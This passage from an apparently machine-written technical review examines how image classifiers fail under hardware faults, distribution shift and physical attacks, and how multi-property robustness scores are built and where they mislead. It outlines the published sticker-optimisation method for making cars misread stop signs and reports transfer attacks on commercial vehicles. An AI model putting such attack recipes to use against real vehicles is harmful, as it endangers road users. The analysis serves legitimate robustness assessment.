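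Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, reduce the number by grouping values. For each layer and bit position, their program divides the values into ranges within which flipping that bit changes the number by a similar amount. For the top exponent bit, for example, 0.5 and 3 belong in different ranges. The program then gives each range k a number of injections proportional to

Wₖ · √( rₖ(1 − rₖ) ),

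where Wₖ is the share of values in the range and rₖ is a risk score between 0 and 1, calculated from the size of the change. Common ranges with an uncertain outcome therefore get the most injections. If p̂ₖ is the share of injections in range k that changed the answer, the overall estimate is Σ Wₖp̂ₖ.

On a small CIFAR-10 network, this took 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, compared with 740,354 injections and more than seven hours for an earlier sampling method. Bires and colleagues had tested every possible activation fault in this network, and the new estimates were closer to the true failure rates than the earlier method's. For one ImageNet transformer, the number of injections fell by a factor of 72.

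That factor depends on a setting that the researchers could check against exhaustive results only on the small network. With their most cautious setting, the saving was still between 6 and 15 times across five networks. The method speeds up the estimate for a given kind of fault, here a single flipped bit in a 32-bit number, but it cannot show whether real hardware fails in that way.

### How realistic a single random flip is

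Tung and colleagues simulated permanent defects in individual logic gates of an NVIDIA data-centre processor, using more than three million hours of simulator time. About half of the corrupted output values were zeros. Another 48% were wrong but valid numbers, and only 1% were infinities or "not a number" values, which many software checks look for. Fewer than 40% of the bit-flip errors involved just one bit, and exponent bits were the least affected.

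Errors as large as 10³⁸ therefore seem rare when a logic circuit is defective. But neutrons that strike memory cells should flip a top exponent bit about as often as any other bit.

Single-bit tests can also give failure rates that are much too low. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (dos Santos and Kritikakou, 2022) measured the misdetection rate of YOLOv3, an object-detection network, in a neutron beam and found it was 8.66 times the rate estimated by single-bit injection. Injecting more complex faults, taken from a simulation of the hardware, brought the software estimate close to the beam measurement.

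More detailed simulations do not necessarily agree with one another. Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages*, tested the same kind of matrix-multiplying unit at four levels of detail. With 32-bit numbers, the share of faults that corrupted the unit's output was 5.3% in an emulated circuit, 64.4% in a logic simulation, 87% in a structural model and 32.7% in a high-level model. They attribute the differences partly to how many storage elements each description contains. Such figures may help compare two designs tested in the same way, but they are poor estimates of a chip's failure rate. A corrupted output also may not change the class that the classifier predicts.

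Random faults also say little about deliberate ones: as *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) argues, well-chosen flips do far more damage.

### Electromagnetic pulses and particle beams

Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, used a small magnetic coil to disturb the chip in a USB stick that runs image classifiers. After finding a sensitive spot, they sent one pulse per trial, either while the network was running or one second before it started, and had the network classify 512 ImageNet pictures. Each row of the table gives the share of 256 trials that ended in each outcome, to the nearest percentage point.

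| Network and time of pulse | Lasting collapse | Device failure | Smaller change in accuracy | No real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, while running | 24% | 19% | under 1% | 57% |
| ResNet-18, before the start | 18% | 13% | 0% | 68% |
| ResNet-50, while running | 31% | 19% | 3% | 48% |
| ResNet-50, before the start | 27% | 20% | 0% | 54% |
| VGG-11, while running | 19% | 40% | 16% | 25% |
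| VGG-11, before the start | 29% | 12% | 23% | 36% |

In a lasting collapse, accuracy fell from above 70% to 5% or less and stayed there until someone reloaded the model. The stick kept returning answers as usual. Checking the weights when they are loaded would not prevent this, because a pulse could corrupt a model already idle in memory. Regularly classifying a few pictures with known answers would reveal the collapse. The 18–31% of trials that ended in collapse are not a failure rate for normal use, because the researchers chose a spot and a voltage that caused many faults.

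Particle beams come closest to a failure rate, because they speed up a natural cause of faults. Scaling the result back to natural conditions gives

failures per billion hours = (errors / neutrons per cm²) · 13 · 10⁹,

where 13 is the number of high-energy neutrons that cross a square centimetre each hour in New York, a value used in *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020). Coelho and colleagues exposed Google's Coral chips to a beam for 266 hours, equivalent to about 29 million years of natural exposure. Few errors changed the class in any of the six transformers they tested.

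Beam experiments cannot show where in the chip an error began. Coelho and colleagues partly solved this problem by running separate pieces of the network in the beam, recording their corrupted outputs, and then feeding those outputs into the complete network. Their finding about the first stage comes from this combination of beam testing and injection.

Ahmadilivani and colleagues used a beam to test whether the choice of pictures affects the result. They ran two vision transformers on graphics processors with error-correcting memory switched on. One set of pictures contained the 32 correctly classified ones with the smallest gap between the two highest class shares. On these sets, answers changed at a rate equivalent to about 11 per billion hours, or one in roughly 10,000 years of continuous operation. A million such processors would produce one changed answer about every four days.

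This rate was 7.79 times the rate for randomly chosen pictures. The factor is uncertain because, at the average neutron dose, the random sets for one transformer would have produced only about two errors each. The software tests on the full ImageNet validation set are stronger evidence. In those tests, faults changed more than half of the answers where the gap was below 0.01, but only about 1–2% where it was near 0.9.

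A random sample of pictures from the operational profile is the right choice for estimating a network's average failure rate, though 32 pictures are too few. Ahmadilivani and colleagues conclude that random pictures can severely underestimate a network's vulnerability, which is true of its vulnerability on difficult pictures.

### Training for faults and for attacks

Developers can also prepare a network for faults by flipping bits during training, which is called fault-aware training. Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025) tested this on two 8-bit networks in *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*. When a loss of one percentage point in accuracy was allowed, a CIFAR-10 network withstood three times as many flips as it did after ordinary training, and a smaller digit-recognition network withstood about 50% more.

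These gains apply only if the hardware protects the sensitive 32-bit values, because flips there made training unstable. The number of flips in training also matched the number in each test, so the finding that accuracy did not drop in the absence of faults seems to come from networks trained without faults. It does not show how much accuracy a network trained with many flips would lose on a fault-free chip.

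Adversarial training may make hardware faults more harmful. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) zeroed a growing share of the weights in a small digit classifier. The adversarially trained version began to lose accuracy earlier than the ordinary one, and the difference became clear once more than 20% of the weights were faulty. They cite an earlier study that found the same pattern in fully connected networks.

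They also pruned the adversarially trained network by removing its smallest weights and then retraining it. This had no consistent effect on fault tolerance. When injected faults set 40% of the remaining weights to zero, average accuracy was 70.4% without pruning, 93.6% with 40% pruned and 72.4% with 80% pruned. But each average comes from only five runs, and the standard deviation without pruning was 31 points.

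Setting a fifth or more of the weights to zero is also very different from a neutron flipping one exponent bit. A pruned network may have fewer stored weights for a fault to hit, but the test removes this advantage by setting the same percentage of the remaining weights to zero. The study is a reason to test robust networks separately for hardware faults, but it does not establish that they fail more often in use.

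### The same model on different devices

Devices without hardware faults can also produce different classifications. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) used five phones to photograph the same pictures on a screen and ran one network on the photographs. Accuracy was similar for all the phones, between 59% and 64%, but for 14–17% of the pictures the network classified at least one phone's photograph correctly and at least one other's incorrectly. Similar accuracy doesn't rule out such differences, since two phones whose photographs are each classified correctly for 60 of 100 pictures could differ on as many as 80.

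Most of the disagreement came from differences in how the phones process and compress photographs, and from differences between their cameras. Converting the same raw photographs with two different programs changed whether the classifier was right for 14.1% of them. Saving them in four file formats changed this for 9.7%, and using three levels of JPEG compression changed it for 7.6%.

Cidon and colleagues isolated the effect of the processor and operating system by running the network on identical stored files on another five phones. The classifications differed between phones for only 0.64% of the pictures. Two of the phones decoded JPEG files differently from the other three, and the classifications no longer differed when the files were PNGs. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) explains that some decoding programs use a faster, less exact version of the same calculation.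 It reports that accuracy usually falls when the decoder in use differs from the one used in training, so developers should use the same decoder for both.

Rounding could still make chips produce different results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the format cannot store 100,000,001. Subtracting 100 million before adding the 1 gives 1. Chips that add numbers in different orders can therefore produce slightly different scores. In the PNG test, rounding differences changed no answers, but the test covered only one network on five phones from 2020 or earlier, and is weak evidence about chips that convert a network to 8-bit numbers.

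The network had low confidence on most of the pictures where the phones disagreed, as it did on the pictures where hardware faults most often changed its answer. Further training can reduce the disagreement. After ordinary fine-tuning on Samsung photographs, the network's answers for a Samsung phone and an iPhone differed on 7.2% of pictures. Adding a penalty for differences in the network's internal values between matching photographs from the two phones reduced this to 3.9%, or to 4.2% with only ten iPhone photographs per class.

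## Field trials and records of classifiers in use

An attacker who wants to make a car's classifier mislabel a road sign usually cannot edit the camera's images and has to alter the sign itself. This is harder than a digital attack because the camera photographs the sign from many distances and angles and in different light, and it may not pick up a very faint change. Printers also cannot reproduce every colour, and the attacker does not control the background.

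### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, searched for a single set of stickers that would work under all these conditions. The search minimises

λ · ‖M · δ‖ + N + E[ L(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y*) ].

Here δ is the change to the sign, and M restricts it to chosen areas. The first term keeps the change small, and λ sets that term's weight. N is a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The last term is the average loss for the class the attacker wants, y*, which was a speed limit of 45 mph. It is averaged over photographs xᵢ of a stop sign from different distances and angles and in different light, along with copies that software had cropped or brightened. Tᵢ tilts and shrinks the stickers to match each photograph. Averaging over these views favours stickers that work from most positions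 over stickers that work perfectly from one.

Eykholt and colleagues chose where to put the stickers by first running the search over the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated the changes in a few places. They then put black and white stickers in those places, shaped to look like graffiti, which most people ignore.

"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" (Eykholt et al., 2018) describes tests of a stop sign altered with stickers. The classifier had been trained to recognise 17 kinds of US road sign and was 91% accurate. It read the altered sign as a speed limit sign from all 15 test positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. The researchers then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph, filming with a phone from the car, and classified every tenth frame. The classifier read 84.8% of these frames as a speed limit sign. It made no errors on an unaltered stop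 sign.

Eykholt and colleagues knew the classifier's weights and cropped each picture around the sign by hand, two advantages that a real attacker might lack. With a rougher, partly random crop, the share of pictures classified as the speed limit the attack targeted fell to 70%, although the classifier still misclassified 90%.

A car also needs an object detector to find a sign in the scene before it can classify the sign. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that detectors at the time still recognised the altered signs. Eykholt and colleagues replied with an improved attack that fooled the YOLO detector.

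Later work put the pattern on other surfaces. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker for the camera lens, so the attacker does not have to touch the object. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) designs camouflage for vehicles in a driving simulator. When the camouflage was printed on film and wrapped around a 1:18 model car, it succeeded in 66–73% of cases against three groups of research networks. The success rate was lower than in the simulator, whose scenes did not closely match the real ones. Because the test used a model car and research networks, it is weak evidence about commercial products.

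### Tests on commercial cars

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), altered signs consistently fooled the sign recognition of one commercial car on the road. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks work on commercial cars in general, using four popular models from 2023 and 2024. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which gave five functions to attack.

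The researchers used three published hiding attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. Hiding attacks use stickers to stop a car from recognising a sign. Because the cars' software is secret, the researchers designed the stickers on two public networks and hoped that the effect would transfer. Of the 30 combinations of attack, network and function, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. This is a success rate of 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer to other networks in the original papers.

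Three runs are too few to measure the success rate of any one combination, since an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. But the other 28 combinations failed in all 84 runs, so as a group they are very unlikely to succeed often under these conditions. The runs took place in a sunny rooftop car park at 5 mph. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the cars had unusually long to recognise each sign.

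Wang and colleagues think memory explains much of the difference between the cars and the research networks. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. A hiding attack on such a car has to work during the whole approach, because the car stores the sign even if it recognizes it only briefly. If the attack has an independent 90% chance of success in each of six stretches of road, it succeeds in all six only 53% of the time.

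To estimate the effect, they measured the attacks on research networks and calculated how often each attack would defeat a system with this kind of memory. The first two columns show results for the network that the attack was designed on, and the last two show averages over six other networks.

| Attack | Same network, average over distances | Same network, with memory | Other networks, average over distances | Other networks, with memory |
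|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' (RP2) | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 hid the sign from the network it was designed to attack almost every time at distances beyond 20 metres, but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. The average over distances therefore overstates its success at close range.

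Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Wang and colleagues do not know why that car was so vulnerable, but suggest that its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms or used an older network.

The same memory makes it easier to fool a car with a fake sign, because the car only has to recognise the fake once. In the calculations for other networks, SIB's fake signs succeeded 64.2% of the time, compared with 12.4% for its hiding attack. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so the 6.7% does not measure the risk from fake signs.

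Recognition errors do not always change how a car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete driving system, which also tracks objects and plans its path. It also cites an attack in which patches on the road surface made an automatic lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could have reacted.

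### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Classifiers in use also fail without an attacker, and sometimes the software around the classifier prevents an error. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses in eleven Thai clinics that used a Google system to look for diabetic eye disease. Clinics usually sent photographs of the eye to a specialist, which could take up to ten weeks. The new system was meant to give an answer in under ten minutes and had identified the disease with more than 90% accuracy in earlier tests, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Medical AI Was Super Accurate in a Lab*.

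The system rejected poor-quality photographs, and poor lighting in the clinics made many images unusable. The technology site TechRecipe reports that more than a fifth of the images yielded no diagnosis. Slow internet connections delayed uploads, and work or travel made it hard for many patients to return for another attempt. Retinal Physician's review *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* puts the share of rejected images in Thailand at 8% to 39%.

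When the quality check rejects a photograph, the screening service has failed that patient, who leaves without a result, even though the rejection is not a classification error and may well have prevented one. If a system rejects 20% of photographs and classifies 95% of the rest correctly, only 76% of all photographs lead to a correct answer. A less strict check would produce more answers but probably more errors too, so an assessor needs both the rejection rate and the accuracy on accepted images.

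The classifier itself seems to have worked well in Thai clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a larger trial, which screened 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Specialists reviewed every image as a precaution. In total, 31.5% of the patients were referred onwards, but this figure combines eye disease, poor vision and unusable images, so it does not measure classifier errors.

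### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, which drives the car while a person supervises. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

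The agency upgraded the investigation in March 2026, when it had identified nine crashes. The summary of the first phase, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), focuses on the part of the software meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well and warn the driver. Tesla introduced it in 2021, when the company began removing radar from its cars. In the crashes the agency reviewed, this software either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before impact. In additional crashes identified through Tesla's answers, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

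Tesla began developing an update in June 2024. The company analyzed the nine crashes and concluded that the update might have affected three of them. The upgraded investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* says this stage usually comes before a recall.

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, which conditions it cannot recognise, and how much time passes between a warning and the system handing over control. The agency also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA had not yet decided whether to seek a recall, and Electrek (2026) notes that the agency could also close the case.

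In such a crash, glare may blind the camera, the network may miss the vehicle ahead, the monitoring software may fail to detect the problem, and the driver may react too late. The glare is an environmental shift, and the missed vehicle is its effect on recognition. The monitoring failure is a failure of out-of-distribution detection, and it is the defect that NHTSA alleges. More accurate recognition would help, but so would an earlier warning to the driver, even if recognition did not improve.

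The cause is even less clear in another NHTSA investigation, opened in October 2025, into traffic violations by cars with Tesla's system switched on. Most of these violations happened at intersections. If a car runs a red light, the network may have misread the light, or it may have read the light correctly and other software may have made the wrong decision. A count of violations does not distinguish the two.

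### Whether attackers use adversarial examples

Criminals and pranksters evade classifiers, but it is disputed whether they use anything like the attacks that researchers study. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers on defences assumed an attacker who receives a random picture and may change it only within a small perturbation budget. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make an unnoticeable change, but found no convincing example.

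Gilmer and colleagues' best-known example is the stop sign. An attacker who wants cars to miss it can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. Stop signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with a missing sign anyway. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that developers should accept more errors on ordinary signs in exchange for resistance to tiny alterations.

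Some real evasions involve large, obvious changes. Spammers get past filters by putting their advertisements into images they design from scratch. People who illegally stream films or boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and some have hidden films inside 360-degree videos to escape YouTube's copyright checks. Viewers notice the changes but don't mind because they want to watch the film. These are adversarial examples in the broad sense, but they lie far outside the usual perturbation budgets.

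Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms, and found no case that came from adversarial examples or from an attacker who used gradients. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system gave uncertain results for 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, and the pages in a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades.

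This is good evidence that simple methods work but weaker evidence that nobody uses advanced ones, because the sample contains only pages that made the detector uncertain. An attack that made the detector confidently classify a phishing page as harmless would not appear in it. Apruzzese and colleagues leave open whether real attackers compute gradients, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Their economic argument seems stronger. An attacker will choose the easiest method that works, and a commercial system often has several layers of defence. Facebook's spam detection, for example, first blocks attempts to send many messages or test inputs, then applies a mixture of learned and ordinary rules, and delays its response so that the attacker gets little feedback. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector in as few tries as possible, the winning team needed 320 and the third-placed team 608,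 and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for software that detects network intrusions, because outsiders normally cannot see its weights or send it test queries.

Published lists of "real-world" attacks do not refute the critics either. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It points out that academics carried out some of these attacks on real products without malice, which shows that the attacks are possible but not that anyone else would want to carry them out.

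Defenders of the research reply that attackers adapt. Spammers moved their text into images because filters could detect it as plain text, and attackers whose simple tricks stop working may turn to a systematic search. The search does not need gradients, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file instead. Testing with gradients reveals many of the same weaknesses sooner. The tests on commercial cars support this reply to some extent, since stickers designed on a public network fooled one of the cars every time. Coding agents can already break weak defences for a few dollars and will probably make such attacks cheaper, which weakens the economic argument.

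A second reply is that worst-case tests expose general weaknesses even where there are no attackers. The evidence is mixed. Ford and colleagues linked adversarial examples to errors under random noise, but Taori and colleagues found almost no link between adversarial robustness and robustness on ImageNetV2. Searching for small adversarial changes would also have been a poor way to predict the problems with dark photographs in a Thai clinic or dust on an American road.

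The critics seem right about stop signs and the usual perturbation budgets, but their case against attack searches themselves is weak, particularly for spam, fraud and malicious software, where people earn money by evading classifiers. In those fields, an assessor should let the search make the changes that real attackers make, however large, such as rewording a message or rebuilding a web page.

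### Limits of field records

An assessor who wants a failure rate from field records has to know how often people used the system. If n is the number of uses, k the number of known failures and r the share of failures that anyone reports, the rate is

k / (r · n).

For Tesla's system in poor visibility, k is nine crashes, and the public record contains neither n, the miles driven in those conditions, nor r. NHTSA has asked for the monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, but those totals would not give n because they combine clear days with foggy ones. Without n, the crash rate in poor visibility cannot be calculated.

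The reported share r can be well below one. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes with the system in use, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Reports can also arrive late. Tesla did not report the fatal crash of November 2023 until June 2024. If a driver takes over in time, there is no crash to report, even if the network made the same error. Companies have little reason to publish successful evasions of their classifiers, because the descriptions help other attackers.

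Even a complete list of failures is hard to use if readers don't know which classifier produced them. Wang and colleagues name five car models and say they tested four of them, but under an agreement with the manufacturers they do not say which four, or which one the stickers fooled. Software updates cause a similar problem, because a record that covers several years combines the failures of many versions. NHTSA has therefore asked Tesla which software version the car had in each crash and whether it had the relevant updates.

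## Studies that measure several properties of the same classifiers

A developer choosing between two classifiers may want to know whether the one that resists attacks is also accurate on foggy images, and whether it signals when it is likely to be wrong. Most studies test one such property, each on its own set of classifiers, so nobody can combine their results into a profile of a single classifier. A few studies measure several properties of the same classifiers, and some of them combine the results into one score.

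### Five scores and their average

Corso and colleagues tested 521 networks on three tasks from the WILDS collection: recognising animals in camera-trap pictures (iWildCam), land use in satellite images (FMoW) and cancer in tissue slides (Camelyon17). They gave each network five scores, which normally lie between 0 and 1.

The accuracy score is simply clean accuracy, p. The shift score is the average accuracy under three shifts, divided by clean accuracy:

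(p₁ + p₂ + p₃) / 3p.

Two of the shifts are real, such as new camera traps or another hospital, and the third is simulated corruption at the lowest severity. The attack score is a similar ratio,

p_A / p,

where p_A is accuracy under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 3/255.

The calibration score uses the expected calibration error. To calculate this error, the assessor groups predictions by stated confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting them by group size. Suppose that a classifier makes 60 predictions with confidence 0.9 and gets 80% right, and 40 with confidence 0.6 and gets 55% right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and the error is 0.08. If e₀ is the error on clean pictures and e₁ to e₃ are the errors under the three shifts, the score is

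1 − (e₀ + e₁ + e₂ + e₃) / (4 · 0.5).

The 0.5 is the error of a two-class classifier that is always certain and right half the time.

The last score measures out-of-distribution detection. Corso and colleagues run four detectors and calculate for each the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a random familiar one. This measure is known as AUROC, and guessing gives 0.5. The score is the average of the four:

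(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) / 4.

The overall score is a weighted average of all five, and Corso and colleagues give each a weight of one fifth.

The attack score comes from only 128 pictures, so sampling error alone can move the accuracy under attack by almost nine points either way. The unfamiliar inputs for the camera-trap networks were satellite images, tissue slides, cell images and random noise, none of which resemble an animal in a forest. A high detection score is therefore weak evidence that a network would flag an unknown species as unfamiliar. Testing only the mildest corruption is also a limitation, because *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that one network's advantage over another can disappear when the same shift becomes slightly stronger.

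### Whether the properties go together

The table gives R², the share of the variation that a straight line explains, for some pairs of scores.

| Pair of scores | iWildCam | FMoW | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift and calibration | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy and attack | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy and calibration | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy and shift | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Shift and attack | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
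| Attack and calibration | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

Of the 30 R² values across all pairs and tasks, 24 are below 0.2. Shift robustness and calibration rise together on all three tasks, most clearly among networks pretrained by other developers on large general datasets (R² from 0.42 to 0.78). Clean accuracy and adversarial robustness are weakly negatively correlated. Corso and colleagues interpret the low values as a sign of underspecification, because choosing a network for one property does not determine the others.

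The advice to measure every property that matters seems right, but the low R² values don't show that the properties are independent in general. Corso and colleagues sorted the networks into seven groups by training method and subtracted each group's average before calculating the values. The table therefore compares networks trained in similar ways and leaves out any trade-off between training methods. Noise in the scores also lowers R². The straight lines that Miller and colleagues found relate clean accuracy to accuracy after the shift, not to the ratio of the two, so the near-zero values for accuracy and shift do not contradict them.

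Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 ImageNet networks on nine properties, including accuracy, calibration, three kinds of robustness and the number of weights. They found that accuracy and adversarial robustness rise together, the opposite of the result on the WILDS tasks. The two findings are compatible because Hesse and colleagues pooled networks of all sizes and kinds, and a newer network with more training data may well do better at both. They also compared 11 networks with adversarially trained versions of the same designs, which had lower average accuracy (74%, down from 82%). *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), which tested 55 ImageNet networks, also reports that within a single design, adversarial robustness trades off against robustness to natural changes. For a developer deciding how to train a given network,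 the comparisons within a design are more relevant.

The link between shift robustness and calibration also has an exception. On average, image-text networks such as CLIP kept all of their accuracy on sketches, silhouettes and other unusual renditions, while comparable ordinary networks kept 56%. But the image-text networks' calibration error was more than seven times that of the ordinary networks.

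Measuring every property separately takes a lot of work, so a diagnostic that could replace those tests would be useful. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, propose checking how differently a network processes different classes internally. These differences shrink on images from a shifted distribution, but the paper does not test adversarial attacks.

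### Side effects of training for one property

In tests by Corso and colleagues, only adversarial training consistently raised the score for robustness to attack. It had little effect on Camelyon17, where the networks already resisted attack fairly well, perhaps because the dataset has only two classes and so gives an attacker fewer decision boundaries to cross. On iWildCam, it lowered clean accuracy and tended to lower robustness to distribution shift too.

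Other methods improved several properties at once. Combining the outputs of up to five networks (an ensemble) raised the best overall score by about 0.12 on average across the three tasks. Random changes to the training pictures raised it by about 0.08, as did starting from a network already trained on a large collection (pre-training). These gains compare the best network in each group with the best ordinary one, which favors groups with more attempts. Pre-training also substantially reduced adversarial robustness on Camelyon17. Three methods designed for distribution shift, which use information such as the hospital a slide came from, did not consistently improve shift robustness.

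Whether adversarial training helps with corrupted images depends partly on the measure used. *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Spratling, 2023) trains the same small network, ResNet-18, in several ways. One of them, PixMix, blends training images with fractals and similar patterns. The last column divides accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean images.

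| Data and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on simulated corruptions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.5% | 74.6% | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 83.9% | 75.7% | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, PixMix | 94.1% | 88.3% | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 76.7% | 49.7% | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 57.5% | 47.3% | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100, PixMix | 73.7% | 62.9% | 0.85 |

Adversarial training greatly improves the ratio on both datasets, but mainly because it lowers clean accuracy. It raises accuracy on corrupted images by about one point on CIFAR-10 and lowers it by more than two on CIFAR-100. PixMix does far better on corrupted images from both datasets, but gives almost no protection against attacks.

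On ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks kept 62% of their clean accuracy under simulated corruption, compared with 66% for ordinary networks, a difference that was not statistically significant. Multiplying these shares by clean accuracy gives about 46% and 54% of corrupted pictures classified correctly, so the ordinary networks were clearly more accurate. On sketches and other renditions, the adversarially trained networks kept slightly more of their clean accuracy (63%, compared with 60%), but the same multiplication suggests that they were two or three percentage points less accurate.

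One kind of robustness can also rise sharply while the other falls, even without adversarial training. Hesse and colleagues tested 19 networks retrained with A1, a long modern training recipe that does not use attacks. Under attack, these networks kept 47% of their clean accuracy, compared with 12% for the usual versions, but under simulated corruption they kept only 6%, compared with 50%. They suggest that the recipe moves the class boundaries away from the training images but fits the network too closely to that kind of image. Such high resistance without adversarial training could also be a sign of hidden gradients, although Hesse and colleagues report that AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions overall.

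These results give little reason to use adversarial training to deal with bad weather or poor cameras. It may help under strong random noise, as in the *PRBench* results, but methods designed for image corruption help more with corrupted images and reduce clean accuracy less.

### What an average can hide

Suppose that two networks have these scores on the five-property assessment:

| Network | Accuracy | Shift | Attack | Calibration | Detection | Average |
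|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The averages are equal, but under attack network A classifies 4% of pictures correctly and network B 31.5%. A makes fewer errors than B if attackers supply less than about 27% of the pictures and the rest are clean. A is therefore the better choice for a camera trap, but probably the wrong one for a filter that people are paid to evade.

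A shift score based on a ratio can also favor the less accurate network. A network whose accuracy falls from 60% to 57% has a shift score of 0.95, while one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 81% scores 0.90, although the second is right far more often after the shift. The accuracy score corrects for this in the overall average, but not when networks are compared by the shift score alone. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) and Hesse and colleagues also use ratios.

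Even the overall average can be badly misleading in an extreme case, such as the classifier that always answers "dog". On a test set with ten equally common classes, its accuracy is 0.10. No shift or attack changes its answers, so both ratios are 1, provided that the classes stay equally common. If its confidence is always 0.1, it is perfectly calibrated, because it is right 10% of the time, and its calibration score is 1. It can't detect unfamiliar inputs, so its detection score is 0.5. The average is 0.72, higher than that of either network in the table.

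Corso and colleagues acknowledge that averaging loses detail and describe the score as one tool among others. They write that the application should determine the weights, and that they chose equal weights for their own analysis. In a plain-language summary he wrote alone, Corso adds that the score is not meant to be comprehensive and that evaluations should reflect the operational context.

Weighting the scores helps. If the attack score counts for 60% and each of the others for 10%, network A gets 0.36 and network B gets 0.56. But in any weighted average, a high score on one property can make up for failure on another. A required minimum for each property would prevent this, but Corso and colleagues set none because the acceptable level depends on the use.

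Hesse and colleagues combine their nine properties differently. They reject a plain average because the properties have different scales, and an average of ranks because a tiny difference can change a rank, as can adding new networks to the comparison. Their QUBA score measures how many standard deviations a network lies from the average of the networks tested:

Σ wᵢ · (sᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

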